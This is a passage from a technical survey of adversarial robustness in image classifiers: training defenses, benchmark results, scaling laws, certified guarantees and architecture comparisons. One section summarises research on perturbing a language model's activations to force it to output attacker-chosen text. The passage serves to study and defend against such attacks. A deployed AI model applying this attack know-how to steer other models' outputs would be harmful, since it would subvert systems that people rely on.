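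To explain this, they analysed very wide fully connected networks when p is close to 1. Each training image then contains only a faint trace of the original, but averaging over many images in a class cancels much of the noise. The score that the network learns for class i is, apart from terms that don't help tell the classes apart,

average over pixels k of xₖ · (mean of pixel k in class i − mean of pixel k in all classes)

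The network picks the class whose average training image most resembles the input. This holds for any number of layers, many kinds of unit and any noise distribution that is independent across pixels. Networks 2,048 units wide matched the prediction well when p was above about 0.9 and deviated from it at lower values.

This result concerns corruption during training and doesn't show how fast errors grow as a test image is corrupted. It is still relevant to the fourth view, because the learned rule is essentially the nearest centroid classifier, which Tanay and Griffin use as the reference for measuring a boundary's tilt. Heavy noise masks the low-variance directions that an ordinary network can use. If networks of different depths learn the same boundary, they should also be equally sensitive, but Tahmassebpur and colleagues didn't attack their networks to test this. Their derivation also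 covers only fully connected networks, not the convolutional networks and transformers that people normally use for photographs.

### Language models and other tasks

The best-measured regularity outside image classification comes from Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector of d numbers called activations. The attacker adds a perturbation to the activations of the first a tokens and tries to make the model continue the text with a random sequence chosen in advance. The longest sequence that the attacker could force half the time was proportional to a:

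longest sequence = κ · a

Fort then calculated how many bits of activation the attacker needs to control for each bit of output. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, one token has 2,048 activations of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. By controlling them, the attacker could determine about 128 output tokens. Each output token is worth 15.6 bits because the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the attacker needs 16.3 bits of activation per bit of output.

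| Model | Activations per token | Output tokens controlled per attacked token (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
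| TinyStories, 33 million | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |

The last column stays between 15 and 25 across the Pythia family, although the largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Fort calls the column remarkably constant, which is fair for this family, but across all the models it varies more than threefold. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 differ by almost a factor of two despite having the same size and the same number of activations, so something about training evidently changes the constant, as it does A in the power law.

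Fort considers these results evidence that adversarial examples arise when the input has many more dimensions than the output. The results show that the number of dimensions limits how much output an attacker can control. But one would expect a proportional relationship from counting, since each extra output token adds conditions for the perturbation to meet and each extra attacked token adds values to adjust. The search also put no limit on the length of the perturbation, so it doesn't show how small a harmful perturbation can be. The power law for images is about that minimum size, so the two laws are hard to compare despite their similar form.

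*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) applies the idea of logit gaps to whole tasks. It assumes that damage to a language model disturbs the margin by which the right answer outscores the others, so tasks with smaller margins fail earlier. If the harm grows with the variance of the disturbance, halving a task's margin quadruples the rate of decline. The same damage that leaves one task at 90% of its original score would leave a task with half the margin at about 66%. The paper compares eight models and labels this analysis exploratory. If it is right, even a single model loses different abilities at different rates.

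The argument from logit gaps doesn't apply to tasks with a numerical output, because they have no decision boundary. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) estimate an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of input noise, and compare datasets by how this bound grows with the noise. For a nearly linear network, slight random noise should raise the mean squared error in proportion to the square of the noise's size, because errors in opposite directions cancel to first order.

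The evidence is thinnest for segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection and speech recognition. Miller and colleagues cite work on object detection, language and magnetic resonance imaging that found similar linear trends between performance on ordinary and changed test data, but these trends don't show how errors grow with perturbation size. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers have concentrated on street noise and background chatter rather than adversarial sounds. Cubuk and colleagues tested only classifiers that give each image one label. Their argument could extend to segmentation, where the share of wrongly labelled pixels should at first grow in proportion to ε if the logit gaps of individual pixels also extend down to zero. A detector or speech recogniser combines many such decisions into one output, so a single exponent may not describe how its errors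 grow.

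## How far noise augmentation and adversarial training help

In most classifiers, errors grow at a similar rate as a tiny perturbation gets larger, but training can greatly change how many errors a perturbation of a given size causes. The two main methods alter the training images but keep their labels. Noise augmentation adds random noise, and adversarial training adds the most harmful perturbation that an attack can find.

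### Training on random noise

Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks outperformed people on the distortion used in training but did poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't help with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look similar to people.

By contrast, Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength made it better at handling many ImageNet-C corruptions it had never seen. Choosing the noise distribution to be as harmful as possible during training improved the results further. These results are compatible with the earlier finding if the benefit depends on the type and strength of the noise.

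Even good noise training can lower accuracy on some kinds of image corruption. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues became more accurate on grainy and blurred pictures but less accurate on pictures with fog or low contrast. Yin and colleagues (2019) explained this in terms of frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the noise hides fine detail first. A network trained on noise therefore learns to rely on low-frequency patterns, which are the ones that fog and low contrast mainly change.

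Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, each with the same l2 norm. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks tolerated only the lowest frequencies. Both noise augmentation and adversarial training made networks more tolerant of high frequencies and less tolerant of low ones. Yin and colleagues recommended training with a more varied set of image alterations.

Training on varied alterations helps most when some of them resemble the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues (2021) measured this resemblance using a network's internal features and found that accuracy was higher when the training alterations were more similar to the test corruptions. Several methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did considerably worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the benchmark.

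In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) compared 39 image alterations one at a time. For each, they trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, adding an altered copy of every image, and tested it on 17 sets of noisy, blurred or restyled pictures. Without the altered copies, the network averaged 38.85% accuracy on these sets. Stretching parts of the picture with a distorted grid raised this to 42.98%, and darkening helped most, but a wavy distortion lowered it by 3.5 points.

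Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't have to lower accuracy on clean images, since the grid distortion also raised clean accuracy from 89.06% to 94.92%. Two problems weaken this evidence. Every clean accuracy they list is a multiple of 1/256, and they trained in batches of 256, so they probably tested on only 256 clean images. They also doubled the training set for the altered networks without reducing the number of passes, so those networks got twice as many training steps.

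None of this comes close to protecting a network from an attacker. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move it a Euclidean distance of 1.74 towards the decision boundary. If the boundary were that far away, the flat-boundary formula of the second view would give an error rate of about two in a trillion in noise with σ = 0.25, but the network Ford and colleagues trained at that noise level misclassified 37.8% of noisy test images.

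### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label, and δ is any perturbation within the limit. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so each training step runs PGD against the current weights to approximate it, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If PGD misses the worst perturbation, the network doesn't learn to resist it.

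Many recent networks are trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss has one term that penalises misclassifying the clean image and another that penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Increasing the weight of the second term favours robustness over clean accuracy.

The repeated attacks require a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs far more images. Of two WideResNet-70-16 entries on RobustBench from October 2020, the one trained only on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with additional images has 65.87%.

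### Robust accuracy since 2017

The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 has changed under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on RobustBench, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

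Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on a mix of real images and 300 million synthetic ones from image generators. Amini and colleagues' *MeanSparse* (2024) suppresses small variations of the internal features around their averages in a network that has already been adversarially trained. This weakens the effect of a perturbation more than it harms ordinary classification.

The MeanSparse network still led the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained networks from it. The newest of these networks dates from 2024, so progress on the leaderboard appears to have stalled.

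On ImageNet, the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record robust accuracy of 38.61% at that limit, and by the time of Bunzel's survey the best was 62.12%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did better with a network outside that ranking. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, they trained a large vision transformer on about a billion web images and reported beating the previous record by 11.4 points. To save computation, they used attacks of only two or three steps and shrank most training images to 84 by 84 pixels. The network they released has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0%.

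### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel measured this drop by comparing each robust network with published results for ordinary training. The last column below includes only robust networks whose exact architecture also has a published result for ordinary training.

| Test | Best network, clean accuracy | Best network, robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
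|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. When Bunzel includes approximate architecture matches, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 rises to 17.5 points. That figure is probably too high, because the baseline for at least the top network, 95.34%, is an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

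These averages include many older networks, and the loss of accuracy on clean images has since shrunk. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary WideResNet in the earlier table. But it is also much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images, so the gap would probably be wider if the ordinary network had the same size and data.

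### Other kinds of perturbation and larger sizes

An l-infinity limit of 8/255 defines a cube around each image. The cube's corners are 1.74 from the image, but it extends only 0.031 when a single pixel value changes. Training inside it doesn't directly teach a network to resist larger changes to a few pixels. An l2 limit of 0.5 defines a ball that includes such changes, but if every pixel value changes equally, each can change by at most 2.3/255. This is one reason robust accuracy is higher in the l2 test.

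Robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over unevenly to others. The ImageNet network of Wang and colleagues was 70.4% accurate under l2 attacks but only 46.7% accurate under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. These limits aren't equivalent, so the figures show only roughly how much protection is lost. MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended networks more broadly, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the worst-case accuracy over all the attacks was below random guessing.

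Ford and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are still sensitive to perturbations slightly larger than those they trained on. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small residual network with ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% for perturbations of 8/255, 33.30% for 12/255, 22.29% for 16/255 and 11.48% for 32/255. Giving every picture the same label would score 10%. Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a change of 32/255 can hide or alter what a small picture shows.

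### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, as measured by FID, a score for how far their statistics differ from those of real images (zero means no difference).

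They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Picture quality affects two of the terms:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

The other letters, including ε, are constants fitted to the results, so ε is not a perturbation size here. The formula also predicted the loss on two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it.

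The formula gives the best balance between network size and data for a fixed amount of computation. With good pictures, both should grow roughly as the square root of the computation. Previous record holders had trained networks that were too large on too little data. A network with 79 million weights beat an earlier record holder with 267 million by about one point, using the same computation for training.

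The formula also predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy. With perfect pictures, E is about 0.48, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with over 10²¹ for their own best network. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

The extrapolation is uncertain because it spans almost nine powers of ten and every network in the study was a WideResNet trained in much the same way. A better architecture or training method could follow a different curve. The formula is more reliable for the near future, where it predicts that extra computation alone will bring only slow gains.

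### Perturbed images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the predicted ceiling on the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team classified these images, first with the perturbation and then without it. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling.

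The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. An image counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four judges, one of which was the AI model GPT-4, labelled it correctly. In 39% of the invalid images, the perturbation had created a recognisable object of another class, so most people made the same mistake as the network. In the others, the original object was too unclear to recognise.

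This happens because tiny static-like changes no longer fool a robust network, so the attack has to alter broader patterns that people also use. Some objects in the small CIFAR-10 pictures are so faint that a change of 8/255 can turn a horse into something else. The original label is then wrong for the altered picture, and a classifier that keeps it doesn't recognize the picture any better than one that changes its answer. It also means that the small size of the 8/255 limit isn't enough to make people robust to these changes, as the third view's argument from human vision suggested it was.

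The close match between 90.46% and the ceiling may be partly a coincidence. People's accuracy on the 2,629 images was about 64% with the perturbation and about 89% without it. They therefore misclassified roughly 300 of the clean images, which accounts for about a third of their errors on the perturbed ones. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, and three researchers are a very small sample.

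Invalid images account for only a minority of the network's failures. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The remaining 1,902 failures were on images that people could label.

### Randomized smoothing

Every robust accuracy given so far could fall if someone found a better attack. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The classifier also has to be trained on noisy images, because otherwise its labels for the copies rarely agree.

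Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far such a vote is safe. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The vote can't change if the image moves by less than

radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in l2 distance. This is the flat-boundary formula of the second view with p = 1 − μ, but here it holds for a boundary of any shape. Moving the image by a distance r lowers the winning label's share to no less than

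Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The share falls that quickly only if the boundary is flat and the image moves straight towards it. With any other boundary or direction it falls more slowly, so the label keeps its majority at least until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the classifier's answer on a single image, which a tiny perturbation may still change.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. This is a useful distance in l2 terms. But a change of the same size to all d pixel values has an l2 size of √d times that change, so the l-infinity guarantee is only

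σΦ⁻¹(p) / √d

The guaranteed change per pixel value is about 5.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 0.76/255, less than one brightness step, for a 224 by 224 colour image with 150,528 values. Guaranteeing the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 with the same p would take noise with σ = 2.6, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved that the guarantee also shrinks with image size for a wide range of other noise distributions if the noise is independent for each pixel. An actual attack might need a much larger change, because the guarantee allows for the worst possible decision boundary.

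The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. The method can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is only 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. A larger σ extends the radius but hides more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test images at an l2 size of 0.5, which is a third of a brightness step per pixel if every pixel changes equally. Guarantees can also come from building a network whose layers can stretch a perturbation only slightly, unlike the AlexNet layers that Szegedy and colleagues analysed. Among such networks on CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a best guaranteed accuracy of 49.0% at an l2 size of 0.42, from a network with 71.6% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network keeps 87.28% accuracy at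 0.5 under AutoAttack, but without a guarantee.

### What the limits imply for the geometric views

The results count most clearly against the third view. On CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, the clean error rate doesn't explain why ordinary networks are sensitive. An ordinary WideResNet has almost the same clean error rate as the best robust one (5.2% versus 6.4%), but its robust accuracy is zero, compared with 75% for the robust network.

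The second view correctly predicts that noise training helps only a little against an attacker. The frequency experiments support the sixth view, as does the loss of clean accuracy, which would be expected if a network ignores useful but fragile features. The shrinking accuracy loss suggests that a network with enough data can replace much of what it gives up.

The first and fourth views are harder to judge from these limits. A nearly linear network and one with unconstrained directions should both improve when training penalises their response to small perturbations, and neither view predicts how much of the improvement carries over to a different norm. The fifth view attributes the remaining errors to the high dimension of the class regions, which Salvatore and colleagues found even in their most robust networks, but a shortage of training data could explain those errors equally well. No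 view yet predicts the exponents α and β, which determine how quickly larger networks and more pictures reduce the loss.

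## How far changes of architecture help

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 75%. Researchers have also tried changing a network's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it contains and how they connect. One such change, anti-aliasing, makes networks more stable when a picture shifts. The effect of architecture on errors under small pixel changes is harder to measure, because networks with different architectures have usually also been trained differently.

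### Searching through thousands of designs

In 2017, Cubuk and colleagues used a program to search for robust network designs. The program proposed small convolutional networks, and the researchers trained each one for ten passes through 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with adversarial perturbations on half the images in each batch. The program then learned to propose designs with high accuracy against FGSM perturbations of size 8/255.

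In one search of 9,360 networks, adversarial accuracy correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of parameters. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that larger networks seemed more robust in earlier studies because they were also more accurate on clean images. But among networks with over 85% clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy still varied by 22 percentage points.

That range overstates the effect of a typical design change. The standard deviation was only 2.6 points, and a few thousand random draws from a normal distribution that narrow would span nearly 20 points. Some of the variation must also come from chance in such short training runs.

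The best designs stayed ahead after longer training. One from a second search, which used PGD for adversarial training, reached 50.1% accuracy under seven-step PGD and 93.2% on clean images. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 50.0% under the same attack, and its clean accuracy was 5.9 points lower. However, they trained it only on adversarial images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

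A fairer comparison is with a design that the same search method chose for clean accuracy alone. With the same adversarial training, the robust design was 17 points more accurate under PGD, despite having fewer parameters (3.5 million versus 4.9 million). Seven steps of PGD are a weak test by current standards, and AutoAttack didn't exist yet, so the true difference could be smaller.

### Batch normalisation

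Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, which speeds up training by subtracting a unit's average over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. Galloway and colleagues argued in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that it makes networks easier to attack. According to *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), their experiments showed that the faster training and occasionally higher clean accuracy came with lower robustness.

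The fourth view suggests that this may be because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the signals of units that hardly vary. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits in a similar way, their linear classifiers became much more fragile. Networks with batch normalisation can still be robust, since WideResNets normally include it and are among the most robust CIFAR-10 networks after adversarial training.

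### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early studies reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies had compared models that differed in size and training. They compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with the transformer DeiT-S, which has about 22 million and similar clean accuracy on ImageNet.

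With ordinary training, DeiT-S was slightly more accurate than the other model under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.25/255 (22.1% against 17.8%), but both fell to 0% at 4/255. The table shows their accuracy at 4/255 after adversarial training.

| Network | Unit | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
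| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

GELU is similar to ReLU but smooth, with no sharp corner at zero. Transformers use it by default, and using it in ResNet-50 closed the entire nine-point gap in robustness. Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust to these attacks. Their result also shows that a small change of architecture can matter more than replacing convolution with attention.

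The two models still had different training recipes, because neither did well with the other's. ResNet-50 failed to train with the transformer's optimizer and became unstable in training with the transformer's strong data augmentation. DeiT-S trained with the ResNet recipe, but its accuracy under PGD was 31.9%, about eight points below that of the ResNet-50 with GELU. The two models were about equally robust when each used the recipe that suited it.

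Training also explained a large difference under another attack, which pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the picture. With ordinary training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentation methods, one of which pastes pieces of one training picture into another, raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

Architecture had a clearer effect on images without adversarial perturbations. The transformer DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.9 points on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and by 9.0 points on a collection of difficult natural photographs. Bai and colleagues attribute most of this lead to the transformer's attention layers.

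The effects of architecture and training are hard to separate on more recent leaderboards. Bunzel points out that the designs common in adversarial training, such as WideResNet-70-16, often differ from those that score highest on ordinary benchmarks. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's survey also used extra training data. The robust ImageNet transformer of Wang and colleagues was trained on about a billion images, so its results are weak evidence about the transformer architecture itself.

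### The law of robustness

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggests that networks may need to be very large to be robust. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. A function with a small L can't change much over a short distance.

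Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n images in d dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1, with labels between −1 and 1. Some of the variation in the labels is noise, meaning that even the best possible prediction from the image would leave an error. If the model's training error is clearly below that noise level, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

L is at least of order √(nd/p)

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n labels, but L is then of order √d. Keeping L constant as d grows takes about nd parameters.

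The proof relies on isoperimetry, the property behind the third view. Isoperimetry implies that a function with a small L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If such a function is close to +1 on some inputs and close to −1 on others, the smaller of the two groups makes up a share of at most about exp(−d/L²) of all inputs. If the labels are random signs, the chance that a given function fits all n of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).

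A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits the labels is at most about

exp(p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

ImageNet's usual training set has 1.2 million images with 150,528 values each, so nd is about 1.8 × 10¹¹. The law therefore suggests about 180 billion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as ResNet-50 has.

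That figure treats every pixel value as an independent dimension. Photographs vary along far fewer dimensions, so the relevant d is an effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure reliably. Bubeck and Sellke started from 14 million images and assumed that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, which gave them an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which with 1.2 million images would require only 48 million parameters. They warn that 40 may be too low, because a low-dimensional set can behave as if it had more dimensions when it is small.

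The constants in the theorem add to the uncertainty. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version in which √(nd/p) is divided by at least 512. Even with all 150,528 dimensions, the minimum number of parameters this version gives for an L of 1 on ImageNet is below 700,000. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the figure of 180 billion, which is extrapolated from the form of the law.

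Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with robust MNIST networks trained by Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images, while the law concerns training error.

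A large network can still be fragile. WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million parameters, which is more than n times d for CIFAR-10 (about 154 million) even if every pixel value counts as a dimension. But with ordinary training, its boundary was about as close to the images as that of the much smaller ResNet-50. The law gives the number of parameters a smooth fit needs, but training may find a different fit. Even a smooth fit may be useless on new images. Bubeck and Sellke describe one that stores every training image and gives each a small bump of the right height, which takes n(d + 1) numbers.

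The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, for example because training stopped early. A large L doesn't prove that most images have an error nearby, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in input space, and that slope may occur far from any image. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the theory to data without the isoperimetric property, but neither of these limits depends on that assumption.

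### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Instead of hoping that training finds a function with a small Lipschitz constant, researchers can build the limit into the architecture. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this produces a guarantee. If a network's list of logits has Lipschitz constant L in l2 distance, the gap between two logits shrinks by at most √2 · L per unit of distance. The label therefore can't change within

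radius = (highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L)

Computing this radius takes one run of the network, whereas randomized smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of the input. With L at 1 and a gap of 1, the radius is 0.71. A large gap guarantees little when L is unknown or huge. If L is set to Szegedy and colleagues' upper limit for AlexNet, nearly 800,000, a gap of 10 guarantees a radius of only about 0.000009.

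The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so most designs keep every layer's constant at 1. The simplest way is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without changing its length. Some methods add a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonal matrices during training, which enforces the limit only approximately. Others use a formula that turns any set of numbers into an orthogonal matrix, or an optimizer that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step.

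Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. They average vectors computed from different patches, using weights that depend on products of those vectors, so the output can change without limit on its rate as the vectors grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees as large as those of convolutional networks.

*LipNeXt*, from January 2026, is the strongest recent result for these architectures. The paper proves that a convolution applied separately to each feature map preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero value, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the map and may change its sign. The network, which has no attention, therefore shifts some of its feature maps by one position instead of using ordinary convolutions, and combines the maps with orthogonal matrices. This takes little computation, which made it possible to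 train networks with up to two billion parameters.

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a strong earlier design, on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation up to the stated l2 size changes the prediction.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
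|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt was guaranteed to classify 22.4% of test images correctly under any perturbation with an l2 size of up to 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind. A perturbation of size 1 spread equally over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by about two thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. LipNeXt's accuracy on unperturbed images was only 41.0%, so the guarantee still comes with a large loss of accuracy.

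Earlier networks of this kind often couldn't fit even their training data well, as one would expect from the law of robustness if L is fixed and p is too small. LipNeXt's clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet rose with its size, which also fits the law, but this is weak evidence because ordinary networks also tend to improve as they grow.

### Random responses and several resolutions

Other designs borrow from biology. Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that imitate this variability. Its main example is a ResNet-50 whose first layers have fixed filters and random noise modelled on the visual cortex of primates, and the noise stays on during testing.

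One study tested how a network with internal noise resists attacks by perturbing each of 100 images in 50 ways and measuring how widely the resulting activations spread in each layer. After adversarial training, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept this spread roughly constant from layer to layer. In the noisy network the spread grew, but the noise also spread out the activations for the clean image. For small perturbations, the clean and perturbed activations overlapped, so later layers couldn't reliably tell a perturbed image from a clean one.

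Noise therefore protects a network by a different mechanism from adversarial training. More noise hides larger perturbations but also blurs the differences between images, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Dapello and colleagues found that a moderate amount of noise gave the most robustness in networks that recognise spoken words. Their accuracy tests on photographs used perturbations of at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit, so those tests don't show that noise can replace adversarial training.

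*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) makes a much stronger claim for a design inspired by eye movements. It reports about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, without adversarial training. The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers can often still be classified as a dog. They therefore attached a classifier to each of several layers and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents any single layer from dominating.

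Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the design with its released code and attacked it more carefully in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Each row from the fourth on adds one improvement to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
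| Gradient averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with another attack lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. Most of the apparent robustness arose because CrossMax and the noise had made the gradients useless to an attacker. The tests covered only 100 images per dataset, and the 72% came from a larger network that was not public, but neither can explain so large a drop.

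Perturbations that turn one class into another often looked meaningful in this design, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan took that as a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues show that this sign is unreliable. Their result also weakens some of the evidence for the fifth view, because a network can produce recognisable samples even when its decision boundary is close to the images.

### Architecture's share when training is fixed

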